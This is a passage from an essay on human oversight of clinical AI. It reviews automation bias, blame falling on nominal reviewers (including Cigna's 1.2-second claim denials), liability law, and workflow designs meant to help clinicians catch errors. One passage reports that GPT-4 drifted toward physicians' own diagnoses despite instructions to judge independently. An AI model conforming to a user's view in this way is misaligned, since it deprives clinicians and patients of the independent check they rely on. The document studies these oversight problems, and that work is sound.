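A reviewer can improve on a model more accurate than she is only if she is sometimes right when it is wrong. Chanda's data suggest that physicians often are, since their first answer was correct in 48 of the 92 decisions the system got wrong. Both were wrong in only 44 of 736 decisions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 94% of the time, more often than the system alone or the physicians who used it. Some of the physicians' correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice.

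Wu and colleagues similarly found that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that people and models have complementary strengths, but the physicians in both studies failed to take advantage of them.

Even if people and models make different errors, the second opinion may not have to come from a person. Wu and colleagues found that combining models from different companies could reduce harmful errors, as long as a strong model did the final review.

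### What the clinician knows and the model does not

Clinicians may also have information that the model lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have. But that advantage disappears if the hospital gives the history to a model that can use it. Facts that nobody has recorded, such as how ill a patient looks, give clinicians a more lasting advantage.

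The physician Robert Wachter makes a related objection to the JAMA essay. He accepts that AI often makes better decisions than doctors when given well-chosen facts, but points out that patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which language models diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when the models received a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, whose reply Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), say that the study tested the wrong thing because participants were describing someone else's illness. A participant might write "bad headache" when the case said it was the worst of the patient's life. They add that in simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's AMIE system better than other physicians at drawing out patients' symptoms and histories.

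Their best evidence comes from 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, then a physician with access to that recommendation saw the patient and made her own. On average, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were virtual and mostly for simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and that the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, so a person still had to decide those. The study supports letting AI handle some routine complaints, but provides little evidence about patients whom a doctor needs to examine.

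Some evidence suggests that clinicians know more than AI models about what will work in practice. *Scalable Evaluation* cites earlier research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at a higher projected cost. In another study, clinicians' plans for outpatient care were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

All of this evidence concerns the quality of decisions, which may not predict what happens to patients. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI adviser improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Ranji wants trials that compare patients' health under AI alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians working with AI. Until researchers run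 them, neither side can show that its preferred arrangement is safer across medicine.

### Consent and rights

Some reasons for human oversight apply even when the model is accurate. A model might correctly identify the treatment most likely to prolong a patient's life, but the patient might prefer to spend her last months at home. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians must continue to weigh patients' circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes.

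Surveys show that many patients want a person involved. Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that American adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI if a clinician was present. They were also more likely to choose it if it performed better, and these preferences conflict when the clinician makes the results worse. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes, one participant wanted to be able to opt out at any time, and another thought that lower-stakes systems could work independently if people could step in when something went wrong. These views are reasons to give patients a choice, but they are not evidence that a clinician's review protects patients from errors.

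Respecting patients' consent and rights also does not always require a clinician to check every output. A doctor can explain a recommendation, find out what the patient wants and change the plan without second-guessing the model's reading of a scan. A right to contest an automated decision requires a person with the power to reverse it, but only when a patient asks. Such a right would produce far fewer false overrides than routine review. But patients can contest only the errors they suspect. A man whom a triage program wrongly ranks as non-urgent may not suspect a mistake, so he depends on someone else to notice it.

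## Oversight that assigns blame without giving control

Requiring a human reviewer can shift blame to that person without changing any decisions. Suppose a triage program ranks 10,000 patients a year and gets 100 of them wrong. The hospital then requires a nurse to confirm each rank, but she has a few seconds per patient and sees only the rank, so she confirms them all, including the 100 errors. Before the requirement, anyone investigating a harmful delay would have started with the program and the managers who bought it. Now investigators have a record of the nurse's approval and may blame her instead.

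### How the blame moves

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. People blame the operator because they can see her, even though she had little control over what happened.

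One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. Elish does not deny that operators make mistakes, but she objects that public accounts dwell on those mistakes and neglect the design that made them likely.

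Clinicians are easy to blame in this way. A radiologist has a licence, her name is on the report, and a lawyer can ask an expert whether she should have seen the tumour. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians and that opacity makes the cause of an error harder to establish. When a model is opaque, attention therefore tends to shift to the clinician, the only participant whose conduct people can examine.

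But a few accidents cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. A radiologist who sees the images also has far more control than the nurse who sees only a rank, so it is fair to hold the radiologist responsible for more.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although research suggests that people do this badly. He argues that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look legitimate to the public, so an agency can adopt one without having to defend it and can blame the human reviewer when it causes harm. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

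Green wrote about government, but the American exemption for decision-support software is similar, because it replaces a regulator's check with a presumed human one. But his premise about human ability is too pessimistic for some medical tasks. Clinicians using the knee-scan model corrected about two-thirds of its errors and rejected almost none of its correct outputs.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends Green's argument to the phrase "human in the loop". It compares the phrase's use to greenwashing, in which companies make a product sound better for the environment than it is. The phrase suits remote-controlled robots, because the operator receives information from the robot's sensors and sends instructions back. In everyday speech, though, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means passing on information, without expecting her to act. *Humanwashing* argues that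 the phrase blurs this difference, so a clinician who merely receives an output can sound as if she controls it.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that organisations have a legal motive to describe a person as involved without explaining what she does, because the GDPR's rules cover only "solely" automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling makes this tactic riskier in Europe, because a score can count as the decision if others draw strongly on it. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how often organisations mislead people. Wilson and colleagues propose to find out by surveying people who are supposed to be in the loop and observing them at work.

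### The case for a named clinician

Even if much of this criticism is right, it may still make sense to hold a particular clinician responsible, because a doctor who must answer for a decision has a reason to examine it carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

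A named clinician also helps an injured patient obtain redress. The patient may never discover why the model failed, but he can ask whether his doctor took reasonable care, and the doctor or her hospital usually has insurance. Without a named clinician, the supplier can blame the hospital's data while the hospital blames the supplier's software. Having a clinician present also matters for trust, since surveys find that it makes people more willing to use medical AI.

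These are good reasons to make someone answerable, but they justify blaming a clinician only for what she could have changed. Accountability can make her more attentive, but that doesn't help her assess a scan the hospital hasn't shown her. A hospital or supplier can pay compensation as well as a doctor can, and patients who trust a decision because they think a doctor checked it are misled if the doctor did not. These reasons therefore give strong support for holding a radiologist accountable when she reads every image herself, but weak support for doing the same to someone who signs denials in batches.

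### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, sent a letter refusing to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, signed the letter. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

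Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

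Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had worked full time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

Many states required a doctor to review such denials. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that having doctors review each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Having them only sign the denials cost much less. Before adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, Cigna estimated that the addition would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

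Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. When Van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because there was no record of an earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna disputes this account of PxDx. On its website, it describes the system as simple code-matching that involves no algorithms or AI. It says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, so nobody goes without care, and that it pays 94% of these claims automatically. It also says that doctors can correct a code and resubmit the claim, that most patients whose claims fail face no extra cost, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

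Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

PxDx is not an opaque model, and many of its denials may have been correct. If the only question is whether two codes match, a doctor adds little by reviewing them for longer. But Cigna promised in its plans that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and that promise is central to the lawsuit.

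Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that it did not use the system on their bills and those plaintiffs had no evidence that it did.

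He allowed the others to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to members and broken California law. Cigna had argued that a medical director made each decision because a doctor approved the denial. The judge held that a plan that promises a decision by a doctor does not permit an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

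Another plaintiff left the case by agreement in August 2026, according to the court's *Order of Dismissal* (2026). The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, lists the two remaining plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then. The parties asked for until March 2027 to finish their written arguments about whether the case can proceed on behalf of a larger group of patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

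The doctors who signed took only part of the blame. Their names appeared on letters and in the press, but the patients sued the company. Courts decide how much legal responsibility a doctor takes on by signing.

### Who is liable under American law

A patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that whether the clinician breached the duty depends on what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side.

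Suppose mammography software wrongly rates an examination as low-risk, and the radiologist agrees and misses a cancer. She is liable if a careful radiologist would have found the cancer and finding it would have prevented harm. The software's rating may help explain her mistake but does not excuse a careless reading. If she rejects the rating and finds the cancer, the patient has no injury to sue over. If she rejects the rating but orders the wrong treatment, a jury will judge the treatment she chose.

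A clinician's hospital is usually liable for negligence by its employees, and it may also be at fault for giving them too little time. The patient can also sue the software's maker, but must normally show that the product was defective. Many states let makers of prescription drugs and devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. If courts apply that rule to clinical AI, a warning in the manual could protect the maker while leaving the clinician responsible for a risk she cannot control.

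Nicholson Price and colleagues suggested in 2019 that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

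The table gives the Americans' average ratings.

| Dose the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, following the AI raised the rating slightly, by 0.42 points, even though the treatment and the harm to the patient were the same whether or not the doctor followed the AI. Doctors who accepted non-standard advice were rated about as highly as those who rejected it and gave the standard dose, so the results do not support Price's prediction.

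German physicians also rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. However, participants rated just one short story, in 2023 and 2024, and none had to reach a verdict with other jurors.

### What the EU's new directive changes

European patients can sue a clinician or hospital under national law, which generally requires them to prove fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, gives patients a separate claim against the manufacturer. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

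An opaque model would make even this difficult without help from the court. Bauer notes that the directive provides for disclosure of evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

If a defective program and a careless doctor together cause an injury, the directive does not let the manufacturer reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. The manufacturer may still be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. This weakens the crumple zone, since a company gains less by arguing that a human should have caught the error.

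A wrong output is not automatically a defect. Even a good cancer detector misses some cancers, and courts will have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from it. The directive requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use, so a patient could argue that the design was defective because the company should have expected clinicians to rely too heavily on the detector. The new rules cover only products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still apply to much of the software already in hospitals.

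The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues point out that it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies another reason to add a nominal reviewer.

### What mock jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

A radiologist who overrules software leaves evidence that can look damaging later. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this by having members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and decide whether the radiologist was liable. One version involved no AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

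Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found the abnormality than if it had also missed it. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI, reports that the study had 1,334 participants and that 72.9% found against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less harsh on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI if they were told its error rates. A juror who knows that the software often raises false alarms can understand why a radiologist might dismiss one.

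Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because a warning from accurate software is a good reason to look again. But jurors see only the overrides that end badly. If a radiologist correctly dismisses 50 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one true warning, only the mistake can lead to a jury trial.

In 2026 the same group published a second experiment, on whether the order of work affects blame. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had analysed it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the scan was read once, compared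 with 53% when it was read twice.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The second reading reduced blame but did not help this patient, though it might help others in practice. Reading twice also takes time. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment does not show whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Bernstein says that perceptions of AI and their effect on human liability are evolving quickly.

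### How fear of blame changes decisions

Given these results, a clinician who fears a lawsuit can protect herself by deferring to the software, whatever she thinks of the image. If the software finds nothing, she can agree, because jurors are more forgiving when both she and the software miss the problem. If the software flags something she considers harmless, she can order another test, because an unnecessary scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer.

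This would weaken oversight most where patients need it. Clinicians who stop looking when the software flags nothing will make more omission errors, while those who investigate every flag will catch more disease but also send many healthy people for tests. In Ambinder's study, most elevated results were in women without cancer, so recalling every woman with an elevated result would mostly bring back healthy women.

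The evidence that fear of liability has these effects on AI users is still indirect. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and manufacturer to share responsibility. The article also notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a lawyer could later find them.

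Experience may reduce clinicians' fear of disagreeing with AI. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a small interview study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they knew the patient's history and had earlier images that the software did not use. Patients in Britain sue under different rules, but the study suggests that clinicians disagree more readily when they have evidence of their own.

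### Signs that a review is nominal

An investigator can look for nominal review without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. The simplest check is to compare the time available for each case with the time needed to read it. A nurse assigned 600 cases in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, even if the hospital's policy requires careful assessment. Signing cases in batches is stronger evidence. Speed alone can mislead, since a doctor may need only a moment to dismiss a duplicate alert. The investigator therefore has to know what the task involves.

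It also matters whether the reviewer sees anything the software did not produce or already use. A radiologist has the images, and a nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating. Even by Cigna's account, its doctors worked mainly from the codes and coverage policy the software had already compared. A reviewer in that position can catch a mistake in the matching but cannot tell when the codes fail to describe a patient's circumstances.

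The best way to judge a reviewer's authority is to look at what happens after they reject the software's decision. If the decision still takes effect until a manager agrees with the rejection, the manager is the overseer. An investigator can ask for recent rejections and check how long each took to change the patient's care.

Some workplaces allow reviewers to reject an AI's output but discourage them from doing so. A program might accept an output with one click but demand a written explanation for overriding it, or managers might rank reviewers by speed. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have fallen behind her colleagues, so the scorecards could discourage careful review even if nobody told her to deny claims. The threat of liability can also discourage overrides when a hospital doesn't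 support clinicians who override the software in good faith.

Finally, an organisation that takes review seriously checks whether its reviewers' overrides were right. Unless someone compares the overrides with what later happened to the patients, the hospital cannot tell which ones corrected an error and which were mistaken, and clinicians cannot learn from either. But if the hospital examines only overrides, clinicians who always agree with the software escape scrutiny.

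## Designs that help clinicians catch errors

Even clinicians with enough time, real authority and their own view of the patient will accept some wrong AI outputs. Hospitals and developers can try to make this happen less often by changing when clinicians see the output, what appears beside it, or who else examines the case. Most of these changes take up clinicians' time, and some that sound protective have achieved little in trials.

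### Recording a judgement first

In a judgement-first workflow, the clinician examines the case and records her answer before seeing the software's, then decides whether to change hers. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people see a suggested answer first and then look mainly for evidence that supports it. The workflow also leaves a record of her independent judgement, which a British hospital could use as evidence that she was meaningfully involved.

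*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 70 American physicians. Forty-three wrote down their diagnoses and next steps before consulting a customised version of GPT-4, and 27 could consult it from the start. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, physicians who could consult the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Physicians who judged first took an average of 11.5 minutes per case, compared with 10.5 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 did well on these cases, so the trial mostly tested whether physicians would accept good advice.

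The order of work also affected the model's answers. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. Although GPT-4 had been instructed to analyse the case independently, its answers shifted towards theirs. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A model that follows the doctor's opinion is less able to correct it. Developers could avoid this by having the software produce its opinion before it receives the doctor's.

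In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging first helps when the software fails. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told all of them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and zero in the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

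Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI output in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the share of errors that participants caught. Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. The first group's unaided answers had not become less accurate over the session, so these participants must have changed some correct answers to match the AI's.

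Only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. The experiment was small, and a real product would rarely fail so fast or so completely, but a clinician who doesn't notice a total failure is unlikely to notice a slight one.

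Patients seem to like doctors to assess a case before seeing the AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in a written scenario looked at the output only after making her own assessment. Participants thought this would protect against over-reliance, but the heart-sound experiment gives little support for that belief. Judging first keeps clinicians practising and gives the hospital an initial judgement to compare with the final decision, but it does not stop a clinician from abandoning a correct answer.

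### Prompts that force a pause or a reason

A forcing prompt interrupts the clinician before she can accept an output. It may make her wait, name an alternative diagnosis or write down why the software could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. People often rely on a quick rule of thumb when they accept advice, and designers hope an interruption will make them reason through the case.

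*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early experiment with 199 participants, found that such prompts reduced over-reliance on AI. People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. The most effective prompts were also the ones participants tended to find frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing prompts failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking and whom hospitals cannot avoid employing.

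Prompts may also lose their effect with repetition. A doctor who must type a reason for every output she accepts will probably start using a stock phrase, much as Bainbridge's plant operators could copy figures into a log without noticing what they were. If she has to give a reason only when she disagrees, she has an incentive to agree.

A prompt burdens clinicians much less if it appears only when they disagree with the software. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied such a prompt at 12 German screening sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Radiologists first read each mammogram with no suspicious areas marked. If a radiologist called the examination normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the alert.

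The software showed this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, or 0.9%. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers in the group. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for ones that the software had classed as neither normal nor highly suspicious, so the alert added about a minute to fewer than one examination in 100. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, but the alert clearly helped them find cancers they had been about to miss.

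However, this alert catches the radiologist's errors, not the software's. If both miss a cancer, their readings agree and no alert appears. To catch the software's errors, a prompt would have to appear when the radiologist agrees with an output that is probably wrong, which would first require a way to identify such outputs.

### Signals of the model's confidence

One possible design shows the clinician the model's estimate of its own reliability for each case, such as a percentage or a coloured light. Many products do not show one. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study. The estimate gives the clinician a reason to look more closely at some patients than at others. Reading it takes a second or two, and most of the added time goes to the extra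 checking that follows.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in their second trial, from June 2026, with 72 physicians. *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. All the physicians had completed at least ten hours of training in using language models. Each reviewed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and then recorded a diagnosis. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two additions: an accuracy anchor, which gives the model's general level of accuracy, and a traffic-light colour showing confidence in each recommendation.

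The same physicians received both additions, so a difference in scores between the groups cannot show which one mattered. The anchor could make people either more or less careful. Vicente and Matute's students followed fewer wrong recommendations after reading that the AI was right 80% of the time, while the 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment may have made participants trust a failing system. Stating the AI's accuracy probably makes people more careful only if the number is lower than they expected.

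Average scores are also weak evidence that the colours teach physicians to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If red lights appear mainly on flawed recommendations, a physician can improve her score by rejecting whatever is red, without understanding what is wrong with it. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, and the light turns red for 1,000 outputs that include 400 of the errors. A physician who checks the red outputs and accepts the green ones can catch at most 400 errors. The other 100 carry a green light, and she may now examine them less carefully than before. She then relies on the light instead of the diagnosis, and she cannot follow how the software calculated either one.

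Researchers could test whether physicians have learned to judge the recommendations or are just following the light by including wrong recommendations with a green light and sound ones with a red light. Physicians who judged the content would catch some of the errors marked green, while those who followed the colours would accept them. Until a signal passes such a test, it is safer to assume that physicians have shifted their reliance to the light. That can still benefit patients if the light is accurate, but the hospital then has to validate the light as well as the recommendations.

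Clinicians do not always heed a warning either, as Wang's study of knee scans showed. *CURE-AI*, a proposal for designing such signals, argues that software should translate its uncertainty into a clinical action. A doctor who sees only "60%" cannot tell whether confidence is low because a blood test is missing, which she can order, or because the scan is ambiguous, in which case she may need a colleague's opinion.

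### Models that hand over uncertain cases

A model can also abstain, withholding low-confidence outputs and leaving the decision to the clinician. This keeps the clinician from anchoring on those outputs. In Wang's study, the least confident outputs misled clinicians more often than they corrected them, which is a good reason to withhold such outputs.

Abstention looks effective in simulations. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* tested a model that classified 92.4% of images correctly. Excluding the 10% of images about which the model was least certain raised its accuracy on the rest to 95.1%, and excluding 20% raised it to 98.2%. At these rates, if the model assessed 10,000 lesions and referred the 1,000 least certain to a dermatologist, about 440 of its 760 errors would remain among the cases she never sees. Referring 2,000 would leave about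 140 but take twice as much of her time.

Simulations usually assume that when the model withholds a prediction, clinicians decide the case as well as they would if the hospital had no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, as in Jabbour's heat-map trial, and decided which of the three possible causes to treat. A patient could have several of them or none. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, about half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

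The table gives the results for those potentially misleading predictions.

| What the clinician saw | Treatment decisions that were right | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the additional unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. Before starting, they had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before were less affected, although they were also older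 and more likely to be physicians.

A real product would probably do worse. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they withheld every wrong prediction and very few correct ones. A model in clinical use would have to decide based only on its own uncertainty. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may also do more harm than an unnecessary one, so abstention could replace a less serious error with a more serious one. Abstention is still sensible where a specialist takes over the whole case, but a hospital should test what its clinicians do when the software withholds a prediction.

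### Evidence the clinician can check

Software can show a clinician the evidence for its answer, such as a marked area on a scan, a laboratory result or a passage from a guideline. She can use this evidence to check the answer itself, which an explanation of the model's calculations would not let her do.

Whether people use an explanation to check an AI's answer seems to depend on how much effort it takes. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. A marked mammogram meets this condition because the radiologist can look straight at the marked spot. A proposed diagnosis with a link to a long guideline may not, and the physicians in Chanda's study were often misled even after checking the sources.

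Developers can make checking easier by linking a claim to the exact potassium result it depends on, instead of to the patient's whole record. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which users were better able to verify and steer a data analysis when software divided it into steps and assumptions they could edit. A clinical version might list the facts the model took from the record, so that a doctor could delete an allergy the patient does not have and run the model again.

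Designs that show the evidence for an answer improve clinicians' understanding the most, because clinicians learn how strong the case for the answer is, though they still may not learn how the model reached it. Opening and reading the evidence takes time, and if clinicians skip that step, the display only makes the answer more persuasive without helping them judge it.

### A second reader

A second reader, either a person or another model, can check the same case. This works best when the two readers make different mistakes. If two independent readers each missed 20% of cancers, both would miss only 4%. In practice, both miss more than 4%, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect and a second reader who has seen the first reader's answer may agree with it.

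The second reader does not have to be a doctor. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and decides whether to involve others. Patients received antibiotics sooner after hospitals adopted this arrangement, but this result does not show how many false alerts the nurses stopped. The reviews take up a nurse's time but spare the treating doctors some interruptions.

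A model can also be the independent reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described by Lehnen and colleagues, two radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected at least as many cancers as the standard two radiologists.

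Independent readers disagree more often, and someone has to settle the disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the use of AI as the second reader on 275,900 past cases. This raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%, but total human workload fell by 30% to 45%.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that used a language model to check clinicians' work. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the model. It checked the record as the officer wrote it and raised a red alert for anything it classified as incorrect or harmful. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe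 and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

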